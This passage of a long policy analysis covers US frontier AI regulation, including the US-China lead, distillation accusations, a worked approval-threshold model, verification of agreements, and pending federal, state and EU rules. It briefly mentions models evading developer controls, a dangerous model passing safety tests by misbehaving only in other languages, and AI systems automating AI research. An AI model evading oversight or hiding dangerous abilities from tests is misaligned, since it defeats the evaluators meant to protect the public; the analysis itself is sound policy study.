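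The evidence is weaker for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Kratsios wrote in July that the government had "information" that this had happened. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two launches were so close together. Fable came out on 9 June and K3 on 16 July, and the Commerce Department's order kept Fable off the market for 18 of those 37 days. Moonshot may well have trained on Claude's answers, but most of the forwarded questions went to Anthropic's older Opus models.

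Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Outside researchers could test this claim on open-weight models if officials explained what they had found.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would produce a better record. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and their methods. Congress would get a report 30 days later and annual updates for three years. Just Security argues that the most valuable finding would be how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't show.

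The allegation is also somewhat at odds with the warning that China will pull ahead. Kratsios wrote in his memo that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. Copying can keep a developer close to the leader, but a Chinese company would need advances of its own to take the lead.

### Whether delay would change the gap

People who fear delay can point out that a seven-month lead would disappear if American companies stopped training for a year and Chinese companies carried on at the same speed. Anthropic argues that AI increasingly helps build better AI, so progress may be about to speed up sharply. A company that got ahead at that point might be very hard to catch. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of export controls.

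Delay can also hurt defenders. During the four to seven months before open models catch up at hacking, banks and hospitals can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A review that delays their access to a model uses up some of that time, unless it also delays open copies of the model.

The argument that delay does little harm starts from the American advantage in computing power. ChinaTalk cites IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation lets China recover about 6.5 months of that. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers also save money by using proven methods and buying training data after the price has fallen. Without any of this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

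If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that slower American progress would leave less for Chinese companies to steal.

Limits on training set American companies back more than late releases do, because they slow the companies directly. But even this setback might be smaller than one would expect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the computing power that American companies use would then shorten their lead by about three months.

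IFP's 6.5-month estimate is the least certain part of this argument because there is little evidence to calibrate it. Chinese companies may owe more of their progress to efficient training than IFP assumes. A ChinaTalk article casts doubt on this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and good ideas spread in both directions.

Effective defences against copying would also weaken the argument. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese companies should fall further behind, but they would have less reason to slow down when American companies do. A delay would then reduce the American lead, though that lead would be larger to begin with.

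The disagreement hardly matters for a short review. Even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, a 30-day wait like the one in the June order would shorten the lead by at most a month, and probably by less, because the developer can keep working on its next model. A year-long halt to training is much riskier, and nobody has the evidence to predict the outcome confidently.

### What a committee should ask for

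When officials or companies bring a claim about a foreign lead to a committee, members should ask for it in writing, with four things attached:

- A range and a level of confidence, for a named ability. Epoch's 80% range for data centres is a good model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's summary of CAISI's 2025 tests, in which NIST quotes him as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", is not.
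- Dissenting estimates, with the reasons for them. In June 2026, the former White House adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)).
- Evidence that would change the estimate. For example, if the new defences against copying work and the gap still doesn't widen over the next year, distillation probably mattered less than IFP thinks.
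- A review date, no more than about six months away. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models that year. By Epoch's measure it didn't, and a law based on that forecast would have needed another look by January.

### What inspections could add

If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also can't show who is renting it.

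*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Every advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that chips were where their owners said they were. Data centres would report how heavily they used their chips, and auditors could test those reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would not show auditors the content of the chip's work.

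Such checks would make a large secret project riskier, but they have gaps. A chip may be busy for innocent reasons. A registry wouldn't cover Huawei's chips unless China took part, and the main incentive Belfield gives for joining, access to advanced chips, weakens as Huawei's chips improve. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia servers in Thailand, so third countries would have to admit inspectors too. Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power, and he accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. A secret project might then need only a smaller, less visible site.

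Belfield was describing proposals, and he warned that building these institutions might take years or decades. According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies were still asking the US government in July 2026 to support work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. In a modest first agreement, each country could declare its largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips in a few of them. Comparing those counts with satellite estimates would show how far to trust the estimates for uninspected sites.

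## How much proof to require, and what happens when it is missing

No test, audit or satellite estimate can remove all doubt about an AI model, so legislators have to decide how much doubt to accept. The right amount depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If approving a dangerous model would do far more damage than refusing a safe one, legislators should require strong proof before approving any model. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, they should approve a model that is probably safe.

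### The approval threshold

Let p be the chance that a model is unacceptably dangerous, H the loss if it is deployed and turns out to be dangerous, and B the benefit lost if officials refuse a safe model. Approval has an expected loss of p × H, and refusal has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. Approval is therefore the better choice when

p < B / (B + H)

If H equals B, the threshold is 50%. If H is 100 times B, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%.

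B is the public's loss from a refusal, which may be much smaller than the company's lost revenue. If customers can get most of the benefit from last year's model, B is only the benefit the new model adds. B also depends on how long the refusal lasts, since the public usually loses less from a three-month delay than from a permanent ban. Similarly, H includes only the harm that happens before someone can stop it.

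### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of models like the one under review are dangerous and that H is 100 times B. A test passes 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. If 150 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the safe ones pass the test, about 1.7% of the models that pass are dangerous. That is still above the 1% threshold, so officials should refuse a model even if it passes. If a second, independent test has the same pass rates, 45 dangerous models and 7,695 safe ones pass both. About 0.6% of these are dangerous, which is below the threshold, so officials should approve a model that passes both tests.

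| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused | Total loss, in units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 500 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Approve after one pass | 150 | 950 | 15,950 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Approve after two independent passes | 45 | 1,805 | 6,305 |

With these numbers, approving every model that passes one test is worse than refusing every model. The two-test rule does best, but it still refuses almost a fifth of the safe models.

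The result depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose both teams test only in English, and the 150 dangerous models that passed the first test misbehave only in other languages. All 150 would pass the second test, which would reject some safe models but no dangerous ones. The chance that a model passing both tests is dangerous would therefore rise slightly, to 1.9%. A second test is worth much more if different people run it with different methods.

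Officials also need some idea of how often dangerous and safe models pass a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends trying the test on a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. The rate for safe models matters just as much. If an attack method breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, officials learn less from five failed attacks than from one failed attack by a method that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

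Kaur also calculates how many harmless answers a regulator would need with the same 100-to-1 ratio, starting from even odds. To favour the view that a model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, the regulator would need 915 prompts with no harmful answer. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need 92,097.

### Claims from people who want a particular answer

The same reasoning applies to threat claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a committee sees a 20% chance that a rival is preparing an AI-run cyberattack. An intelligence agency then reports that the rival is preparing one. The agency would report this 90% of the time if it were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because such reports help the agency get money and authority.

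In 100 such situations, the agency would make 18 true claims and 48 false ones, so on hearing the claim, the committee should raise its estimate that it is true only from 20% to about 27%. If an agency with so much to gain didn't make the claim, the estimate should fall to about 6%. If the agency made the claim in just 5% of the cases where it was false, hearing it should raise the estimate from 20% to 82%.

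A developer's claim that its own model is safe also deserves less weight. A developer is more persuasive when it goes against its own interests, as when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Repeating a claim adds little evidence if everyone relies on the same source, such as the informant behind the claims about Iraq's supposed germ laboratories.

A committee can learn more from the claims it hears by making false ones harder to sustain. It can ask for evidence that would probably exist only if a claim were true, take testimony under oath, and keep a record of which past warnings proved correct.

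A 27% chance that a threat is real may still justify action. If ignoring a real threat would do four times as much harm as acting on a false one, the committee should act whenever the chance is above 20%. A 27% chance might then support a temporary increase in monitoring. It would not support a permanent ban if a mistaken ban would do as much damage as the threat itself, because the chance would have to be above 50%.

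### Detecting a violation in time to respond

No arms control treaty is completely verifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, one of the administration's arms control advisers, defended a missile treaty in 1988 by saying it gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

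For an AI model, this means that detecting a problem and responding to it must together take less time than the problem would take to cause serious harm. OpenAI did both badly before the Hugging Face incident. Its security systems took a month to flag suspicious activity, and the tests continued after that.

Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with the Soviet Union, however good the monitoring, because they thought the United States would lack the weapons or the political will to respond to cheating. An AI law has the same weakness if no official can withdraw a model quickly, or if hospitals depend on the model so much that nobody would dare withdraw it.

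The time available to detect cheating can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After a year it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The figures depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, but any fixed detection deadline has this problem if a cheater can work faster each year.

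Gan also finds that, in his example, a 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a legislature that wants protection as well as deterrence needs much better monitoring.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is limited. Inspectors can measure missiles against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that weak methods can still help in combination. Two independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch three-quarters.

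People may also demand more verification because they oppose the policy itself. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on arms control verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. A committee can ask anyone who says the proof is inadequate what proof would be enough. If no feasible evidence would change their mind, they are objecting to the policy.

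### When the deadline passes

Reviewers sometimes run out of time before they reach a conclusion. The law needs a default rule for those cases, and that rule affects who has an incentive to hurry.

| Default at a missed deadline | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The developer | Models go out unexamined when reviewers are busiest |
| Refuse | Competitors already on the market, and officials seeking concessions | Safe models wait in a queue |
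| Approve with limits | The developer if the limits are loose, its competitors if they are tight | Temporary limits last too long or don't work |

The United States has tried two of these rules for new chemicals. Under the older text of the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, a company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days' notice before making a new chemical, and could begin production if the agency didn't intervene. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, says the agency typically dropped its review of chemicals it had too little information about. Companies therefore had little reason to provide more. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that the EPA reviewed new chemicals on time but usually with little or no test data, and that its process did not ensure a full assessment of the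 risks.

Congress reversed the default in 2016. Under the current text on GovInfo, a company can't begin production until the EPA has made a decision. If the agency misses the deadline, it still has to finish the review, and it normally has to refund the company's fee, though not if the company caused the delay by withholding required information.

The new rule produced long queues. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the EPA typically met its initial 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. Of 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 described delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. In early 2026 the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group that wants faster reviews, counted 446 chemicals under review. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year.

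A strict deadline can cause problems even if missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval. After 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets for reviewing drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's severe safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These drugs may have been harder to assess, although the researchers adjusted for the disease and for how new the treatment was. They also accept that the benefits of faster access could outweigh the harm.

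Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of the automatic approval in OpenAI's June proposal. In the worked example, a missed deadline leaves p at 5%, five times the threshold, so automatic approval would be a mistake. Automatic approval makes sense only for models that officials would approve without a test.

An AI law could adapt a compromise from the chemicals law. When the EPA decides it has too little information, it must prohibit the chemical or limit its use. The company can often start work under those limits while it gathers the missing data. For AI, the default could be a limited release with safeguards on, plus one short extension of the review, for which officials must publish their reasons. The review deadline should be paused while reviewers wait for information from the developer, so that developers can't gain by answering slowly.

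### Staged release

A limited release can be justified on weaker evidence than a full one. Suppose that restricting the invented model to a few hundred vetted organisations cuts H by 95% but B by only 80%. H is then 25 times B, and the threshold rises to about 3.8%. An untested model, at 5%, still shouldn't be released even to those organisations. After one pass, at 1.7%, the limited release is worthwhile but the full release isn't. After two independent passes, officials can allow the full release.

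This works only if the restrictions reduce the danger by more than they reduce the benefit, which is most plausible when the early users are defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers, who need only find and exploit a software flaw, and defenders, who have to find it, write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it. Defenders do best when they get a new AI model first. If both sides get it at once, attackers still have fewer steps to complete, and if neither side gets it, nothing improves. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

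Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so their conclusion about the order of access is more reliable than any exact waiting period. Defenders lose their head start if attackers steal the model or get a comparable one elsewhere.

An early stage limited to trusted users tests a model's reliability much better than its safeguards against misuse. A bank's security team will soon notice if the model is unreliable or breaks the bank's software. But the team has no reason to ask for help with a bioweapon, so six months without an incident is weak evidence that the public won't misuse the model. Officials still need to hire attackers to test the safeguards before the next stage. They should also decide in advance what evidence will allow the model to reach that stage, because otherwise the first stage can become an indefinite delay.

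### Open weights

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, and Khan adds that the developer can't observe incidents after that point. H is therefore larger for an open release than for a closed release of the same model.

If the harm were ten times larger in the worked example, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and the model would need four independent passes instead of two. Openness also has benefits, such as letting researchers study the model and letting hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company. If those benefits doubled B, three passes would be just enough.

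Officials who refuse an open release today can allow it next year, but they can't undo a release once the weights are public. This is a reason to wait even when p is slightly below the threshold, if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the research first, then offering access through a website or paid connection, and releasing the weights last, once people understand the model's safety better. The argument for waiting is weaker if an equally capable model is already available for download, because another release would add less danger.

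### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows p or H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to base limits on expected harm and proposes one for hacking, but acknowledges important uncertainties. Data on biological risks are even scarcer. A developer could also choose a convenient value of p and make a guess look scientific.

But legislators who vote without stating numbers still make an implicit judgement about the odds and the stakes. A legislator who approves a model while believing that it has a 2% chance of being dangerous is treating H as less than 49 times B. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it. Rough estimates are often good enough. After two independent passes in the worked example, approval is the right choice for any starting value of p below about 8%, so officials don't need to settle whether it was 3% or 7%.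 If credible estimates run from 1% to 20%, officials can't decide using the formula alone, and more testing or a limited release makes more sense.

The legislature should choose the ratio of H to B, because that choice is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. Testers can then estimate p. At present developers often do both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that allows deployment if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If the model had an independent 4.9% chance of answering each question, someone who asked 20 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

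Approving models one at a time can also hide the total risk. Many developers measure a new model's risk against a baseline such as the models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, overall risk can rise without anyone noticing. If ten models each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, each would fall below a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 5%.

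Human extinction is the hardest case, because H may be so large that no realistic test could bring p below the threshold. That is a serious argument for refusal, but refusal can also increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's scenarios, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's AI safer but raises the global risk, because a less careful rival catches up. The scenario rests on assumed numbers, so this may not happen in practice, but the possibility means that a committee has to compare the danger of approval with the danger of refusal, even when one seems overwhelming.

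### The victims of caution

The other main objection is that caution hurts people too. A patient may die waiting for a drug that works, and a hospital may suffer a cyberattack through a flaw that a better model would have found. These victims are easy to overlook because they usually never learn what would have helped them. Delay can even increase the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* notes that slow reviews could favour existing chemicals over new ones that may be safer.

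These losses belong in B, but they are left out unless someone estimates them. Officials who hold a model back should have to say in writing who is going without it, for how long, and whether those people could have limited access in the meantime. Developers will gladly supply figures for the lost benefits, but they would produce large figures whether or not the benefits were real, so officials should discount those figures just as they would an agency's warning about a foreign threat.

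## Approval rules in current bills and laws

Members of Congress, Anthropic, and several states have each written rules for deciding when a developer can deploy a frontier model. The rules differ on which models they cover, what a developer has to show, and who checks the evidence and by what standard. They also differ on what happens when a deadline passes, how a developer can appeal, and how much the legislature is told.

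As of 5 December 2026, none of the federal proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, AP reports. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him.

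### Licensing and timed review

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 that the most powerful models undergo compulsory testing by the Energy Department before going on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

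MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff had argued in October that voluntary promises won't last, because a company that takes time over safety falls behind competitors that don't. That is a good argument for putting every company under the same rule, but the rule doesn't have to be a licence, since compulsory testing would also remove the advantage of skipping tests. A licence adds protection when the tests are inconclusive. For that to be workable, the law needs a standard of proof that a safe model can meet.

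The American AI Security Act would instead set a time limit on the review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and it is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

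The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. The NSA could therefore in effect block a model by recommending something nobody can do, such as making jailbreaks impossible. If a staff shortage made it miss the deadline, it could also lose all its influence over a dangerous model on day 61. The bill would be safer if a missed deadline led to a limited release. It would also be fairer to let developers challenge recommendations they could not carry out.

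### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena.

The bill has no licence and no waiting period. Its requirements depend on the developer's size, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

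- Any company that has trained a frontier model would publish a report on each new one's capabilities, intended uses and risks, no later than the day it deploys the model.
- A company that over three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of whether it had.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would also need an independent verification organisation, a licensed private auditor with access to unredacted records at any time.

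The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The verifier has to judge whether the precautions are good enough, using the bill's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives has an unusual rule that would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives a verifier a strong reason to look for faults, even though the developer pays it. It may also encourage verifiers to report every conceivable weakness, since a longer list better protects their licences. The department would therefore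 need to check that warnings were specific enough for a developer to act on.

A poor assessment would not by itself stop a release. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

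Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive each order and a report twice a year on how the secretary was using the power. In June, members of Congress wrote to Howard Lutnick asking for the basis of his export controls. These rules would have given them much of what they wanted automatically.

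The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid the procedure by using export controls and citing foreign intelligence as the reason. If Congress wants these safeguards to apply to every order that takes a model off the market, the clause would have to cover other grounds.

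As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

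Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, the government would specify the topics a safety framework must cover, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

Many safety advocates liked the July bill anyway. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. He called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office collected this and other comments in *What They're Saying*, so the selection is favourable, but several of the people quoted also listed faults. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

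### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and are still working on the text. Maloy is the only Republican of the three. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Officials could stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger", and states could adopt stronger protections.

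Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would put government evaluators inside the companies and have the government set safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that officials could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of these measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would face few of its requirements until September 2028.

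Some delay between enactment and enforcement is unavoidable, because the government must first hire evaluators and write standards. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules and a year for the first safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could shorten the delay by requiring developers to give existing government testers access from the day the bill becomes law.

Senators have been working on a separate draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

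### Anthropic's two proposals

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. No member has introduced it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

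Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. However, the evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards to meet. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

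To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to get an order from a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Anthropic could reply that the court would already have considered that harm when deciding whether the risk was serious enough. But a judge who found the evidence evenly balanced would probably refuse the order, because the draft explicitly gives weight only to the harm from granting it.

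Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also reports that after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that sounds much stricter. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block models that failed independent testing.

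Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend this wait, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. The proposed legal wait is at least four times as long as the voluntary one. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which a wait required of all of them would prevent, so the difference isn't necessarily hypocritical.

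The outline is not a bill, and "authority to block" could still mean having to go to court, as in the October draft. A committee should ask Anthropic to turn the outline into legal text before treating it as support for any particular power. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than either version, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

### A vote in Congress on each large company

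Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would involve Congress most directly. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Jayapal released the proposal as a framework on 1 October but has not introduced it as a bill.

Most of the checking would happen between those votes. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release and would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities. Executives would also certify safety and compliance under penalty of perjury every quarter, or 40 times per charter, according to Broadband Breakfast. The perjury penalty is useful when executives know the facts, but it does little about dangers that nobody at the company has noticed.

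The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a business that had never trained a frontier model might need a vote in Congress. Members would also vote on companies rather than models, so a developer could win its charter with one generation of models and release perhaps dozens more models before members voted again. The framework would give Congress real control over who runs the industry, but decisions about individual models would still depend on federal testers.

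### The laws already in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

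Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get permission before release. CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, which give legislators commitments to hold a company to. But each company writes its own commitments, so a developer that sets a high threshold for danger can release a riskier model than a cautious competitor while both comply with the law.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than California's law does, though neither requires a licence to deploy a model. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

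The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

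This arrangement lets useful models reach the market quickly, but the Commission may be investigating a model that millions of people already use. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a prototype that causes harm during a developer's own tests.

### California's November proposals

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would take California well beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent checks throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has already signed two laws that would help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry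 of AI auditors.

Under the recommendations, companies would have to prove that they were complying. If a company couldn't, a court could forbid it from developing models further until it did, Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the burden on the commerce secretary, who has to justify an order. Companies would also report what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share.

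None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. He has supported the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, legislators could make it effective on signature. If they instead passed it by simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses, though some may not support the strictest version.

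Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Federal law could limit that influence. Anthropic's October draft would have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The narrower July FRONTIER text covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it might have left a state shutdown power in place.

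### The designs compared

| Design | Status on 5 December 2026 | Covers | Who checks | What can stop a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, announced 3 December | Advanced models | Federal government | Refusal of approval | The model stays unreleased |
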